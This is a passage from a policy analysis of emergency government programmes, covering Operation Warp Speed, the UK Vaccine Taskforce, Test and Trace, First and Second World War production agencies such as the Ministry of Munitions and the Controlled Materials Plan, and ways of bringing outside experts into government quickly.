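Slaoui's team looked for existing vaccine candidates instead of trying to invent one. It considered four technologies and chose three, with two companies for each. Pfizer (with its German partner BioNTech) and Moderna used mRNA, which gives cells temporary instructions for making one of the virus's proteins. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson put the instructions in a harmless virus, and Novavax and Sanofi (with GlaxoSmithKline) injected the protein itself. Robertson and Wu list the criteria for moving a candidate forward: early trial data, the prospect of passing large trials, and whether a factory could make it efficiently.

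The reason for spreading the bets across technologies is partly mathematical. D’Souza and Snyder, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, a preliminary draft, give an example based on other economists' estimates from the time. Suppose a government can back four vaccines, and the four most promising each have a 29% chance of working. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

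1 − (1 − 0.29)⁴ = 75%

But three of them use inactivated virus, so all three would fail if that technology did not work against Covid-19. Allowing for this lowers the chance to 63%. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 66%. A committee that ranked candidates one by one would not have made this swap, because the mRNA vaccine has only a 22% chance by itself.

Six vaccine candidates may still have been too few. In 2020 a group of economists called for 15 to 20, at a cost of $70 billion. The last few would each have raised the chance of success by less than half a percentage point, but the pandemic was costing trillions of dollars, so even that small a gain could justify the expense.

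### Paying before the results

A vaccine company normally waits for approval before building much capacity, because the factory is wasted if the vaccine fails. Warp Speed paid companies to start large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running. Economists cited by D'Souza and Snyder estimate that this saved the United States $390 billion if it brought the doses forward by just three months.

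A government can use "push" funding, which covers a company's costs whether or not it succeeds, or "pull" funding, which pays only for success, for example through a contract to buy approved doses. D'Souza and Snyder compare them for five candidates that cost $1 billion each to develop and have a 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% chance of success. With pull funding alone, the company with a 10% chance needs a $10 billion prize to make the investment worthwhile. On average, 1.5 candidates succeed, so if every winner gets the same prize, the government can expect to pay $15 billion. Push funding for all five costs $5 billion, but companies that risk none of their own money may inflate their costs or take grants for hopeless projects. Covering 85% of costs and using a prize to cover the rest would have an expected cost of $6.5 billion.

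Warp Speed paid for both vaccine development and finished doses. Moderna, a small company that had never brought a product to market, got up to $955 million for its trials and then up to $1.5 billion for making and delivering 100 million doses. Pfizer refused development money and took only an order for finished doses.

Money alone could not fix every shortage. One vaccine factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that before the pandemic suppliers could usually ship within a week. The borrowed powers helped with these shortages. By December 2020, officials had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to give priority to 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions, and Warp Speed asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people to serve as quality-control staff at two sites.

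### What ran in parallel and what stayed

The FDA let companies overlap steps that they usually take one after another, but kept the main tests of safety.

| Step | Usual practice | Under Warp Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal studies | Finish before human trials | Some ran alongside human trials |
| Trial phases | One after another | Companies combined or overlapped some |
| Large-scale manufacturing | Mostly after approval | Began during trials |
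| Wait between the second and third trial phases | Up to six months | About three weeks |
| First safety and antibody data from a small group | Required before large trials | Kept |
| Large trial with a comparison group | Required | Kept |
| Follow-up after vaccination | Often longer | About two months after the second dose |
| Decision on release | Full FDA licence | Emergency authorisation by the FDA, with trials continuing |

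Most of the time savings came from waiting less and risking more money, although shorter follow-up meant regulators knew less about rare or late side effects. In October President Trump publicly attacked the two-month minimum follow-up because it ruled out an authorisation before the November election, but the FDA kept it. The regulator had worked unusually closely with the companies, but neither Slaoui nor Kushner could decide for it.

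Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials in late July. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, just under seven months after the announcement of Warp Speed, and Moderna's a week later. Both had shown about 95% efficacy.

GAO concluded that development had generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations, but it was more critical of production. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million target. That was also 32% of the 200 million doses that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. Early manufacturing also went wrong at a plant in Baltimore, where workers mixed up ingredients for two vaccines and ruined enough Johnson & Johnson vaccine for about 15 million doses.

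The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and the budget eventually reached about $18 billion. D'Souza and Snyder quote an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $26 billion a day, at which rate the whole budget equalled about 17 hours of losses. Much of the money moved through a flexible type of agreement exempt from many federal purchasing rules. In *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the policy researcher Amanda Arnold writes that the guide to these agreements is 53 pages long, compared with 1,988 for the ordinary regulations. Arnold thinks the agreements probably suited the emergency but left Congress and the public unable to see clearly where the money went, which also makes fraud and favouritism harder to spot.

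### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 and rebuilt it the next month around Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies. The health secretary asked her on 5 May to chair it. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she says that she accepted the next day on condition that she had a clear mandate, a direct reporting line to the prime minister, and a base in the business department with rapid decisions. At an inquiry hearing, she called the reporting line "worth its weight in gold", saying that there were tensions between the business and health departments and that ministers and officials would have interfered without it.

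Bingham agreed three objectives with the prime minister: to get vaccines for the UK as soon as possible, to help other countries get them, and to prepare for future pandemics. The first clearly took priority. A steering group of academics and people from industry set the strategy. A small panel of ministers, including one from the Treasury, approved the large purchases together, so proposals did not have to wait for each department in turn.

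By 8 December 2020 the taskforce had agreements for seven vaccines, according to an investigation by the National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog.

| Vaccine | Technology | Doses (millions) | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | Harmless virus as carrier | 100 | Contract |
| Novavax | Protein | 60 | Contract |
| Valneva | Inactivated virus | 60 | Contract |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 40 | Contract |
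| Moderna | mRNA | 7 | Contract |
| GlaxoSmithKline/Sanofi | Protein | 60 | Non-binding |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Harmless virus as carrier | 30 | Non-binding |

The five contracts covered 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion, or about £11 a dose. The government expected the whole effort, including manufacturing, delivery in England and help for other countries, to cost up to £11.7 billion. With all seven vaccines, it would have had more than five doses for every resident. Britain's mass vaccination in 2021 relied almost entirely on AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna, and the government cancelled the Valneva contract. Nobody in the summer of 2020 could have picked out those three, so ordering the others looks wasteful only in hindsight.

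Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and gave the first injection on 8 December, before any other European country. In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* of April 2026, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, calls the vaccines one of the success stories of the pandemic and praises the taskforce by name. She wants future plans to provide for setting up such taskforces quickly and for funding many vaccine candidates before knowing which will work. She also recommends a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts and warns against letting the capability of 2019–20 decline. The state had asked everyone to accept a small risk, partly to protect others, and she found that its payment scheme did not do enough to support the few people injured by vaccines.

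Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 vaccines had saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. That estimate compares vaccination with no vaccination. Without a taskforce, Britain would still have bought vaccines, but probably later and from further back in the queue. The taskforce deserves credit for the weeks or months it gained, though nobody can measure exactly how much time that was.

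A participant in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry argued in a closing submission that the programme for new drugs was slower and more bureaucratic than the one for vaccines, and left behind people with weak immune systems, whom vaccines protected poorly. Yet the most important treatment, the cheap steroid dexamethasone, had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021. University researchers had run a large trial, RECOVERY, through ordinary hospitals and shown that the drug worked. They needed fast approvals and a health service that could enrol patients, but they didn't need a leader like Bingham.

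### The first weeks of vaccination in America

American officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020. By 30 December the government had delivered about 12.4 million doses, but only 2.8 million people had received one. The bottleneck had moved from making the vaccine to injecting it, which was mostly the job of states, hospitals and pharmacies outside Warp Speed's control.

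Some of the delay came from the holidays and the difficulty of storing Pfizer's vaccine at about −70°C, but the states also had little money to prepare. Their health officials had asked for more than $8 billion and received about $340 million, and Congress did not pass the larger sums until 21 December. Warp Speed had also taken $700 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency that supports state vaccination programmes, according to D'Souza and Snyder. The transfer made sense for a body with a production target, but it left less money for vaccinating people.

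Vaccination sped up to more than three million doses a day by April, so the early failure was temporary. Britain had less trouble, and by mid-February 2021 it had given first doses to 15 million people, as promised. Bingham's taskforce did not run the clinics either, but it could hand its doses to a single health service with a record of nearly every patient.

### Test and Trace

England's Test and Trace programme had several of the vaccine programmes' advantages. Its head, Dido Harding, a former telecoms executive, at first reported directly to the prime minister. It had plenty of outside staff and, in principle, £37 billion over two years. Clinical Services Journal's *Test and Trace* reports that parliament's Public Accounts Committee found the programme had not achieved its main objective of breaking chains of transmission so that people could return to a more normal life. It also left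 £8.7 billion of its first year's budget unspent.

Testing, the part of the work with a simple target, grew quickly. Britain could carry out 2,100 tests a day on 8 March 2020 and 10,949 on 27 March, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In early April the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The government later reported 122,347 for 30 April, but about 40,000 of these were kits that it had mailed out and counted as tests. The target probably both sped up the building of laboratories and tempted officials to change what they counted as a test.

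Breaking chains of transmission is much harder because several things have to go right one after another. Suppose half of infected people get a test, tracers reach 80% of their contacts, and half of those contacts stay at home. Then

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%

of infected people's contacts stay at home. If tracers reached every contact, the figure would rise to only 25%. Persuading 80% of the contacts they already reach to stay at home would raise it to 32%. With vaccines, one success among six attempts was enough, so adding attempts always helped. A tracing system needs every step to work, and the people who decide whether to stay at home are not on its payroll.

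Test and Trace put much of its early effort into call handling, which was not the bottleneck. The National Audit Office found that its call handlers were actively working for about 1% of their paid hours in mid-June 2020. People who could not afford to miss work had little reason to answer the phone. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* on 19 November 2026. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the report found that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity to keep testing the public in March, and that poor financial and practical support later discouraged people from isolating. The Inquiry wants a single UK-wide system ready for the next pandemic.

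ADPH (2026), the association of the directors of councils' public health teams, welcomes this but wants local government involved from the start, with clear roles and data down to postcode level. It has an interest in arguing for a larger local role, and it also asks for more money. But its members know which streets have crowded housing and whom residents trust, and staff in a national call centre can't easily learn that in a few weeks.

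The Public Accounts Committee's evidence is also limited. It cited two further lockdowns after October 2020, but a more infectious variant was spreading that winter, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the tests. The programme may have prevented many infections and still have been poor value.

### How much was luck?

Much of the scientific work was done before Warp Speed and the Vaccine Taskforce began. Scientists had been developing mRNA medicines since the late 1980s, had learned from earlier coronaviruses which part of the virus to target, and had the new virus's public genetic sequence by 10 January 2020. Arnold calls this combination of ready science and urgent need "in a sense, a lucky break" and warns that the approach could disappoint in a crisis where the science is not ready. The virus also turned out to be a fairly easy target for a vaccine. Researchers have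 worked on an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, at times with ample money, and still do not have one.

The companies were willing as well. Pfizer and BioNTech had started work in early 2020, before either task force existed, and paid for the American development without Warp Speed's money. Their vaccine's authorisation on 11 December would therefore probably have come at about the same time without Warp Speed, though a promised order may have encouraged Pfizer to build production capacity. The case for Warp Speed is stronger with Moderna, which could not have paid for huge trials and new production lines by itself. But the health department had agreed to give Moderna the first $483 million in April, a month before Warp Speed was announced.

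The American programme for Covid-19 tests suggests that the design of the task force mattered as well as luck. It too had working technology, willing companies and $1.5 billion, and it led to 32 authorised tests and more than 840 million units. Americans still got home tests later and in smaller numbers than people in some other countries. D'Souza and Snyder blame the regulators, who treated a home test as a diagnosis for one patient and gave little weight to its use in keeping infectious people away from work. The programme also didn't guarantee purchases, as the vaccine programme had. The comparison is rough, because tests and vaccines are different products.

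### Where else the model could work

Warp Speed's success has led to many proposals to apply its model to other problems. D'Souza and Snyder would reserve the full model for large, urgent problems whose solutions would also benefit people other than the buyer. Robertson and Wu ask whether most of the people involved agree on an urgent, specific goal, and whether the technology has already worked in a laboratory in at least a partly complete system. The Institute for Progress wants a product that the government can define in advance and companies can deliver without a major breakthrough. The experience of Test and Trace suggests a further condition, that a few organisations can do most of the work.

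| Proposal | Can outsiders check success? | Is the science ready? | Who has to deliver? | Likely fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processing rare earths (metals used in electronics) at home after a foreign export ban | Yes, in tonnes | Largely | Mining and refining companies | Good |
| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | Yes, in tonnes | Partly, at high cost | Companies with a guaranteed buyer | Fair |
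| A vaccine against all coronaviruses | Yes, in trials, though slowly | Uncertain | Vaccine companies | Weak for now |
| A treatment that stops Alzheimer's disease | Yes, but it takes years | No | Drug companies | Weak |
| "Curing cancer" | No, since it is many diseases | No | Many separate research fields | Poor |
| Tracing contacts in an epidemic | Partly | Yes | Millions of people | Poor |

The ratings are judgements, and supporters of some proposals would dispute them. The Institute for Progress thinks the model could jump-start a universal coronavirus vaccine. By the institute's own test, this seems premature until someone has a candidate that protects against several coronaviruses in people. D'Souza and Snyder would use only parts of the model for Alzheimer's disease, because a drug company that found a treatment would already have a huge market. One part they would use is backing several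 different approaches.

A goal that nobody can measure is a problem even for a taskforce that has a leader and money. In 2023 the British government set up an AI taskforce, which it said was modelled on Bingham's. The taskforce had £100 million and a chair from the technology industry who reported to the prime minister, but there is no measure of "safe AI" comparable to a trial result or a delivered dose. Within months the government turned the taskforce into a permanent institute with the narrower job of testing AI models, which was probably the right choice.

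A government also can't set up a task force for every suitable problem at once. Warp Speed moved quickly partly because other medicines had to wait while FDA reviewers worked on vaccines. The FDA produced one piece of guidance in two weeks instead of the usual year, but D'Souza and Snyder point out that it lacks the staff to do this for every product. Access to the president or prime minister is also limited. One task force leader with a direct line takes up little of a prime minister's week, but ten, each asking to overrule a different department, would bring back the overload that the task forces were meant to relieve.

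## Building a wartime administration

A task force can speed up one product, but a country at war needs thousands of products at once, and they compete for the same steel, factories and workers. In both world wars, Britain and the United States built large new departments to divide these up. The departments took years to reach full size, and some of the improvements came more from new rules for deciding who got what than from extra staff.

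### The Ministry of Munitions

In the spring of 1915 the British army was short of shells, and newspapers blamed the War Office, the department that ran the army. On 9 June the government gave the job of supplying munitions to a new Ministry of Munitions under Lloyd George, the future prime minister. The National Archives' *Records of the Ministry of Munitions and successors* traces the ministry's growth from four departments to more than fifty as it took on labour questions, contracts and eventually aircraft.

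*The British Empire at War*, a wartime publication, counts more than 5,000 people on the ministry's central staff after fifteen months. The International Churchill Society (2015) gives 12,000 officials when Winston Churchill took over as minister in mid-1917. Arming All Sides' *A Businessman’s Organization* puts the staff at the end of the war at 65,000 "by some estimates", with more than three million workers under the ministry's control. The 65,000 may include inspectors and others outside headquarters, in which case the growth was less steep than it looks. Although the War Office lost the work, its own staff grew from under 2,000 to over 22,000 in just over four years, according to The Long, Long Trail's *The organisation and functions of the War Office*.

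The ministry hired people much faster than its orders produced shells. According to a 1919 summary by General Stanley von Donop, quoted by the National Archives, the supply of shells reached 1.2 million in October 1915, but none came from the ministry's own orders. The ministry's first complete round came in April 1916, ten months after the ministry was created. Von Donop had been responsible for munitions before the ministry took over and had a reputation to defend, but Walter Layton, the ministry's own head of statistics, agreed that its orders yielded nothing before the start of 1916. The delay was not unique to Britain. Strachan (2016) writes in *Shells Crisis of 1915* that industry did not finish converting to war production until 1916.

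The ministry did help sooner by changing how officials shared out parts. Different firms made the cases, propellants and detonators. If one factory lacks only detonators to finish 1,000 shells, and another has 1,000 detonators but no cases, neither can deliver any shells. Moving the detonators to the first factory takes one lorry journey and yields 1,000 shells. Glyn West, an official with ties to the arms industry, stopped trying to meet every factory's needs and sent the available parts to the contractors closest to finishing their orders. This required a few people who knew where the parts were.

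Output rose so much after the new factories opened that by late 1916 Britain could make as many shells for its 18-pounder field guns in three weeks as it had in the whole of 1914. It also made about 240,000 machine guns during the war. But quality suffered, and Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, historians of engineering, describe a trade-off between the number of shells and how well firms made them.

More than fifty departments were too many for one minister to supervise, so in August 1917 Churchill arranged them into eleven groups, whose heads sat with him on a Munitions Council. That November a member of parliament asked how much he had cut the staff. According to Hansard (1917), Churchill replied that he had not reduced the total, because output kept growing and the government kept adding new kinds of war work.

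Britain organised its economy for war faster in the Second World War than in the First. *Lessons Learned?* (Broadberry and Howlett, 2014) compares the two. In the first war, the government introduced controls piecemeal and had a coherent system only for the last eighteen months. Officials drew on that experience to write plans in the 1930s, and when war came in September 1939 they had 50 million ration books ready to issue. Farmers also shifted from livestock to crops sooner. In the first war the shift began only in 1916 and had little effect on output until 1918. In the second it began almost at once, and grain production rose by 81% between 1939 and 1943.

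### Five American bodies in three years

In August 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a board of businessmen to plan how the United States would organise its economy for war. The board recommended a single all-powerful agency. Roosevelt dissolved the board in November and then built up control in stages. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) and *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of the official history by the president's Bureau of the Budget, both describe this sequence.

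| Body | Set up | What it could do | What it lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Defense Advisory Commission | May 1940 | Help speed up munitions contracts and plan policy | Power to give orders |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Regulate production and rank orders by urgency | A single head, and at first control over civilian supplies |
| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Decide how to divide materials among military, civilian and foreign users | Good data, and a way to see its decisions carried out in detail |
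| War Production Board | January 1942 | Direct all war buying and production, on paper | Practical control over contracts, and knowledge of military strategy |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Settle disputes between agencies and issue orders to them | Control over military strategy and some price disputes |

The early arrangements could be absurd. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, ran the Office of Production Management jointly with Sidney Hillman, a union leader. Knudsen also sat on the Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, which made him the superior of its executive director, Donald Nelson. But Nelson gave orders to the Office of Production Management, and so to Knudsen.

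The War Production Board ended this by putting Nelson in sole charge. But he left contracting to the army and navy, because he doubted he could recruit the right people to take it over and feared that trying would slow production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think he may have had little choice, since his board had no staff able to assess so many contracts. This arrangement meant the services could order a ship or a tank before anyone had checked whether there was enough steel for it.

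Even a stronger chairman's authority would have been limited. *Coordinating the War Agencies* points out that whoever could decide what the military received could decide what kind of war to fight. The board's experts usually did not know the strategic plans. They could see that the army had ordered more bombs than its aircraft could carry, but they could not judge whether it needed more bombers.

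By 1943 the disputes had become too big for Nelson to settle. James Byrnes, the head of the new Office of War Mobilization, could settle them on Roosevelt's behalf, so he became known as the "assistant president". Agencies still surprised one another. That spring the official in charge of food learned from a radio announcement that the government would subsidise food prices.

Critics had called for a single head since 1940. The Bureau of the Budget argued that such control was neither essential nor possible before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The bureau was defending its own work, since it had helped design these agencies, but the attack did change what the president could do. Congress soon let him reassign duties that earlier laws had fixed to particular departments. Even so, he did not set up Byrnes's office for another seventeen months.

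Meanwhile, federal civilian employment grew from about one million in 1940 to nearly four million in 1945, and it never returned to its pre-war level. Most of the wartime staff worked for the army and navy, many of them in shipyards, arsenals and depots, so the figure greatly overstates the number of people who prepared or made decisions.

Even staff close to the decisions could lack the authority to make them. By August 1942 the War Production Board had 4,000 employees in about a hundred district offices. According to *Defensive War*, another chapter of the official history, these staff explained rules and helped businesses fill in forms, but until early 1943 they had to wait for Washington to make almost every decision. They often first heard of new regulations from the newspapers.

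### Expanding by contract

The Office of Scientific Research and Development grew mostly by contracting out work rather than hiring. Roosevelt set it up in June 1941 under Vannevar Bush, an engineer, to develop weapons and medicines for the war. It placed more than 2,000 research contracts with universities and companies, which kept the scientists on their own payrolls. The office chose the problems, often with the military, and covered the contractors' costs, including a share of overheads. Under one such contract, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew to nearly 4,000 people working on radar.

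A contract of this kind delegates decisions. Bush's office decided whether to fund a radar laboratory, and the laboratory then made hundreds of decisions about staff, equipment and experiments. Citing work by the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, D'Souza and Snyder find that the office shared Operation Warp Speed's emphasis on speed, its funding of several approaches at once and its early spending on manufacturing. The office also had a committed buyer in the armed forces. Its results included radar-controlled glide bombs and the malaria drug quinacrine.

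This worked because the universities and companies already had scientists who could do the research. The office also needed people who could tell good proposals from bad ones, and it relied heavily on committees of scientists for that. A government without such people can sign contracts just as fast but will not know which proposals are worth funding.

### When every order is urgent

Within six months of Pearl Harbor, Congress had approved almost $100 billion for the war. In the first half of 1942, the armed services placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had produced in its best previous year. Factories could not fill all the orders, so someone had to decide which came first.

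The government did this with priority ratings. Officials marked each contract A, B or C, with ten grades within each letter, and a factory had to complete higher-rated orders first. A contractor could pass its rating on to its suppliers. Each official had good reason to give the top grade, A-1, because nobody would then blame him for a delay. Contractors also used A-1 for their own orders. Soon so many orders were A-1 that the government split the grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added AA and AAA above it.

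Suppose mills can roll 100 tons of steel plate this month, but officials have given the top rating to orders for 150 tons. The mills can't use the rating to choose among those orders, so they fill the oldest first. The navy may then get plate for a ship it will launch next year while the army waits for plate it needs now. In June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications for ratings reached Washington in a week. More clerks could have approved them faster, but each approval would have added another claim on the same limited supplies.

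### The feasibility dispute

A better way of ranking orders could not help much while the total exceeded what the country could produce. In January 1942 the War Production Board calculated that the services planned to buy about $60 billion worth that year, but its economists thought the country could produce only about $40 billion. In March its planning committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, warned that the programmes did not fit the country's capacity. *Full Tide of War*, the official history's account of the next stage, describes how the dispute peaked in October, when Nathan told the board that the plans for 1943, then at $115 billion, were impossible.

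Defenders of high targets argued that the targets made people try harder, and they had some evidence, since American industry produced about 10% more in 1942 than the supposed maximum. But output was still far short of $60 billion, and the shortfall was uneven. Factories ran ahead of schedule on items that were easy to make and behind on the difficult ones that had to go with them. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for eighteen months while the navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Locomotive works had switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more.

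Generals and admirals defended their programmes at the board's meetings, then began to cut them. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in May, rose slightly in September, and ended at $31 billion in November, roughly what industry produced. The civilians had insisted on a feasible total but let the services choose what to give up. This was sensible because the economists knew how much steel there was and the services knew which weapons they wanted most.

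### The Controlled Materials Plan

The board had already tried to replace the ratings. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each factory reported its orders, stocks and needs, and the board decided how much of each material that factory could buy. This let officials avoid giving steel to a factory that lacked the copper to use it. But they had to make these decisions for some 10,000 to 30,000 factories, depending on the count. Opponents warned that if a clerk lost one form, a factory making a vital part for a bombsight might have to close.

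In September 1942 Nelson brought in Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had been working for the army and navy. Eberstadt shut the rival experts in a room together, including advisers from Britain, which already allotted its steel. *Time* reported that he had a new plan six weeks after he arrived. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) limits the plan at first to carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium. The plan worked as follows, with figures for carbon steel in the last quarter of 1943 as an example.

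1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships, said how much metal its programme would need. Together they asked for 19.6 million short tons.
2. The board checked these requests and estimated the supply, which came to 15.4 million tons.
3. Its Requirements Committee divided the metal among the claimants. It allotted 16.7 million tons, about 85% of what they had asked for. This was still more than the expected supply, possibly to press the mills to produce as much as they could.
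4. Each claimant cut its programme to fit its share.
5. The claimant divided its share among its main contractors, giving each an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket. The claimants passed on 15.9 million tons in this way.
6. Contractors gave part of their allotments to their suppliers, who did the same with theirs, until an order reached a steel mill.
7. The mill filled orders that carried an allotment number and reported its shipments to the board.

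Cheating was punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Firms that sold common products to many customers got their metal directly from the board, since no single claimant could represent them.

An official could hand out top ratings without giving anything up, but a navy official who gave 1,000 tons to one shipyard had 1,000 tons less for the others. The plan also needed far fewer central decisions. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) counts fourteen claimants, so with four metals the board had 56 basic amounts to set each quarter. The true number was higher, because the metals came in many shapes and some firms applied directly. Much of the work also moved to the claimants and contractors, though they knew more about what they were making than a clerk in Washington did.

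Even this simpler system was hard to staff. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the plan deal almost entirely with staffing, because few people who understood materials control would move to Washington full time. The board opened schools to teach officials and businessmen the procedure. It announced the plan in November 1942, put it partly into effect in April 1943 and made it compulsory only in July. Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt that February, during a struggle for control of the board.

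### Money, fear and factories

For decades most historians gave the plan much of the credit for American war production. The writer Eliot Janeway pointed out in 1951 that munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942, without the plan, to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff used monthly figures and found that output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. Growth had sped up most clearly in January 1942, the month after Pearl Harbor.

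The metals were also less scarce by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then declined because orders fell. Claimants often passed on less metal than the board had allotted them, which suggests that the allotments had little value. A statistical test could not distinguish the plan's effect on the growth of munitions output from zero, though the estimates were positive for every category except aircraft.

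Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to a gold rush. The government offered generous prices and paid for factories, and companies and workers hurried to take the money. After-tax corporate profits rose by about 40% between 1939 and 1942. Critics had accused the aluminium company Alcoa of expanding too slowly, but it built new plants once the government offered it profitable, low-risk contracts. Production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Fear mattered too, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the money, because the attack on Pearl Harbor also persuaded Congress to spend.

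The country also had a head start, because it was already devoting about 15% of its industrial production to war when it entered and had many unemployed workers. Its existing industry helped too. For example, the army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines, and there is no sudden break in the data on military vehicle production after Pearl Harbor.

The plan did not solve every shortage. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for valves or motors. The board was already scheduling the production and delivery of some scarce parts, and in February 1943 it began scheduling more of them. It later required firms in some programmes to trace each part to the ship or tank that would use it, but dropped the requirement within months because the paperwork took too long.

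This evidence rules out the Controlled Materials Plan as the main cause of the surge in output. It is weaker evidence against the change in the decision rule as a cause, because the most important change, cutting the programmes to a feasible total, came in 1942, before the plan took effect. The summer of 1942 was also a fairly clear test of spending money without such a limit. The services had almost unlimited funds and industry was eager for their orders, yet scores of production lines stopped for lack of materials or parts. Officials seem to have drawn the same conclusion during the Korean War, when, Time reported, they brought back a Controlled Materials Plan because priorities had become tangled again.

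## Bringing outside experts into government quickly

Ferdinand Eberstadt's trouble staffing the Controlled Materials Plan was typical. The experts a government needs in a crisis usually earn more working elsewhere, and some own shares in companies that the government buys from or regulates.

Ordinary hiring is too slow for most emergencies. American federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a job in 2023, and in 2025 the government set a target of under 80. In Britain, filling a post that needs security vetting commonly takes several months, though the time varies by department. A top-secret clearance in the United States took about eight months in 2024, though some people can start work on a temporary one. If hiring took 100 days, someone who applied on the day the Taliban entered Kabul in 2021 would have started nearly three months after the British evacuation ended.

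### Five ways in

Governments have several quicker routes, and each has a price.

| Route | Time to start | Pay | Clearance | Conflict of interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct hire | Usually months, or weeks under special hiring powers | Government scale, sometimes with a supplement | Basic checks before starting, more for secret work | Smallest if the person sells any shares, but they may hope to return to industry |
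| Secondment (a loan from another employer) | Weeks or months, because two employers must agree | Often the usual salary, with the cost shared | As for direct hires | Large if the lender sells to the government or is subject to its rules |
| Unpaid service | Days or weeks | None, which suits people who are rich or still on a company salary | As for direct hires | Large if a company is still paying |
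| Contract | Days if signed beforehand, otherwise often months | Market rates plus the firm's margin | Quick if the firm already has cleared staff | The firm may recommend more work for itself |
| Advisory panel | Days or weeks | Little or none | Only for secret papers | Members may advise on their own industry, but officials decide |

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some non-profit organisations lend staff to federal agencies, but ordinary companies cannot use it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* finds that this and other routes could in principle bring in experts for an AI crisis, but hiring times, security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules slow the process. It proposes a reserve corps of experts who already have clearance, and contracts that cost little until an agency uses them.

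A reserve of outside experts applies the logic of the War Book to people, and clearance is where it would save the most time. It has a particular weakness in AI, though. If an AI company's system caused the crisis, the company would need its best staff just when the government did, and those staff would have the strongest reason to protect the company.

### A dollar a year

An 1884 US law bars federal agencies from accepting most voluntary work. In both world wars, the government avoided the ban by paying executives a dollar a year while their companies kept paying their salaries. The Office of Production Management had about 250 of these dollar-a-year men by January 1942.

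That month a Senate committee under Harry Truman, the future president, called for an end to the practice. It argued that men who meant to go back to their companies would see problems as those companies did and would send work to the big firms they knew, though it did not accuse most of them of dishonesty. Donald Nelson, who had just taken charge of war production, replied that he could not find enough capable people any other way, since many could not meet their financial commitments on a government salary. Truman still disliked the arrangement but let Nelson keep it.

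Large companies won most of the war contracts, as the committee had feared. But the army and navy placed those contracts, and they had their own reason to prefer large companies, which could start at once. So the contracts are weak evidence that the dollar-a-year men were biased. Nelson's claim that capable people were hard to find is easier to believe, because Eberstadt also struggled to find them.

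### Bletchley Park's missing clerks

Britain's codebreaking agency began recruiting before the Second World War. In the late 1930s its head, Alastair Denniston, got Treasury approval to take on 56 senior people and 30 women who knew foreign languages if war came. He drew up a list of suitable academics, and some of them attended short courses, so many could report within days to Bletchley Park, the country house that became the agency's wartime base.

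The agency had about 200 staff when the war began and nearly 9,000 by early 1945, about three-quarters of them women. Most of the staff supported the codebreakers by running machines, typing out and translating messages, and keeping card indexes so that an analyst could find every earlier mention of a ship or an officer.

Britain's codebreaking agency recruited mathematicians more quickly than clerks. On 21 October 1941 four senior codebreakers, including Alan Turing, wrote directly to Churchill about staff shortages. The punched-card section had stopped its night shifts because it was short of about 20 untrained clerks. This delayed finding the settings for German naval cipher machines by at least 12 hours every day. With about 20 trained typists, the codebreakers could also have read more messages from the Middle East. Churchill told his staff to "make sure they have all they want on extreme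 priority" and to report when they had done it.

Another mathematician would not have shortened the 12-hour delay. The codebreakers had tried the normal channels, but their section was small and its work was secret, so they struggled to convince the officials who allocated staff that the work mattered, whereas Churchill could do so in a sentence. His order does not explain all of the agency's later growth, because Britain began conscripting women that December, which gave the agency many more potential recruits. But the letter is good evidence that a shortage of inexpensive staff can waste the time of rare experts.

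### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy health insurance under a new law. Six people managed to enrol on the first day. Dozens of contractors had worked on the site, and nobody was clearly responsible for making the parts work together.

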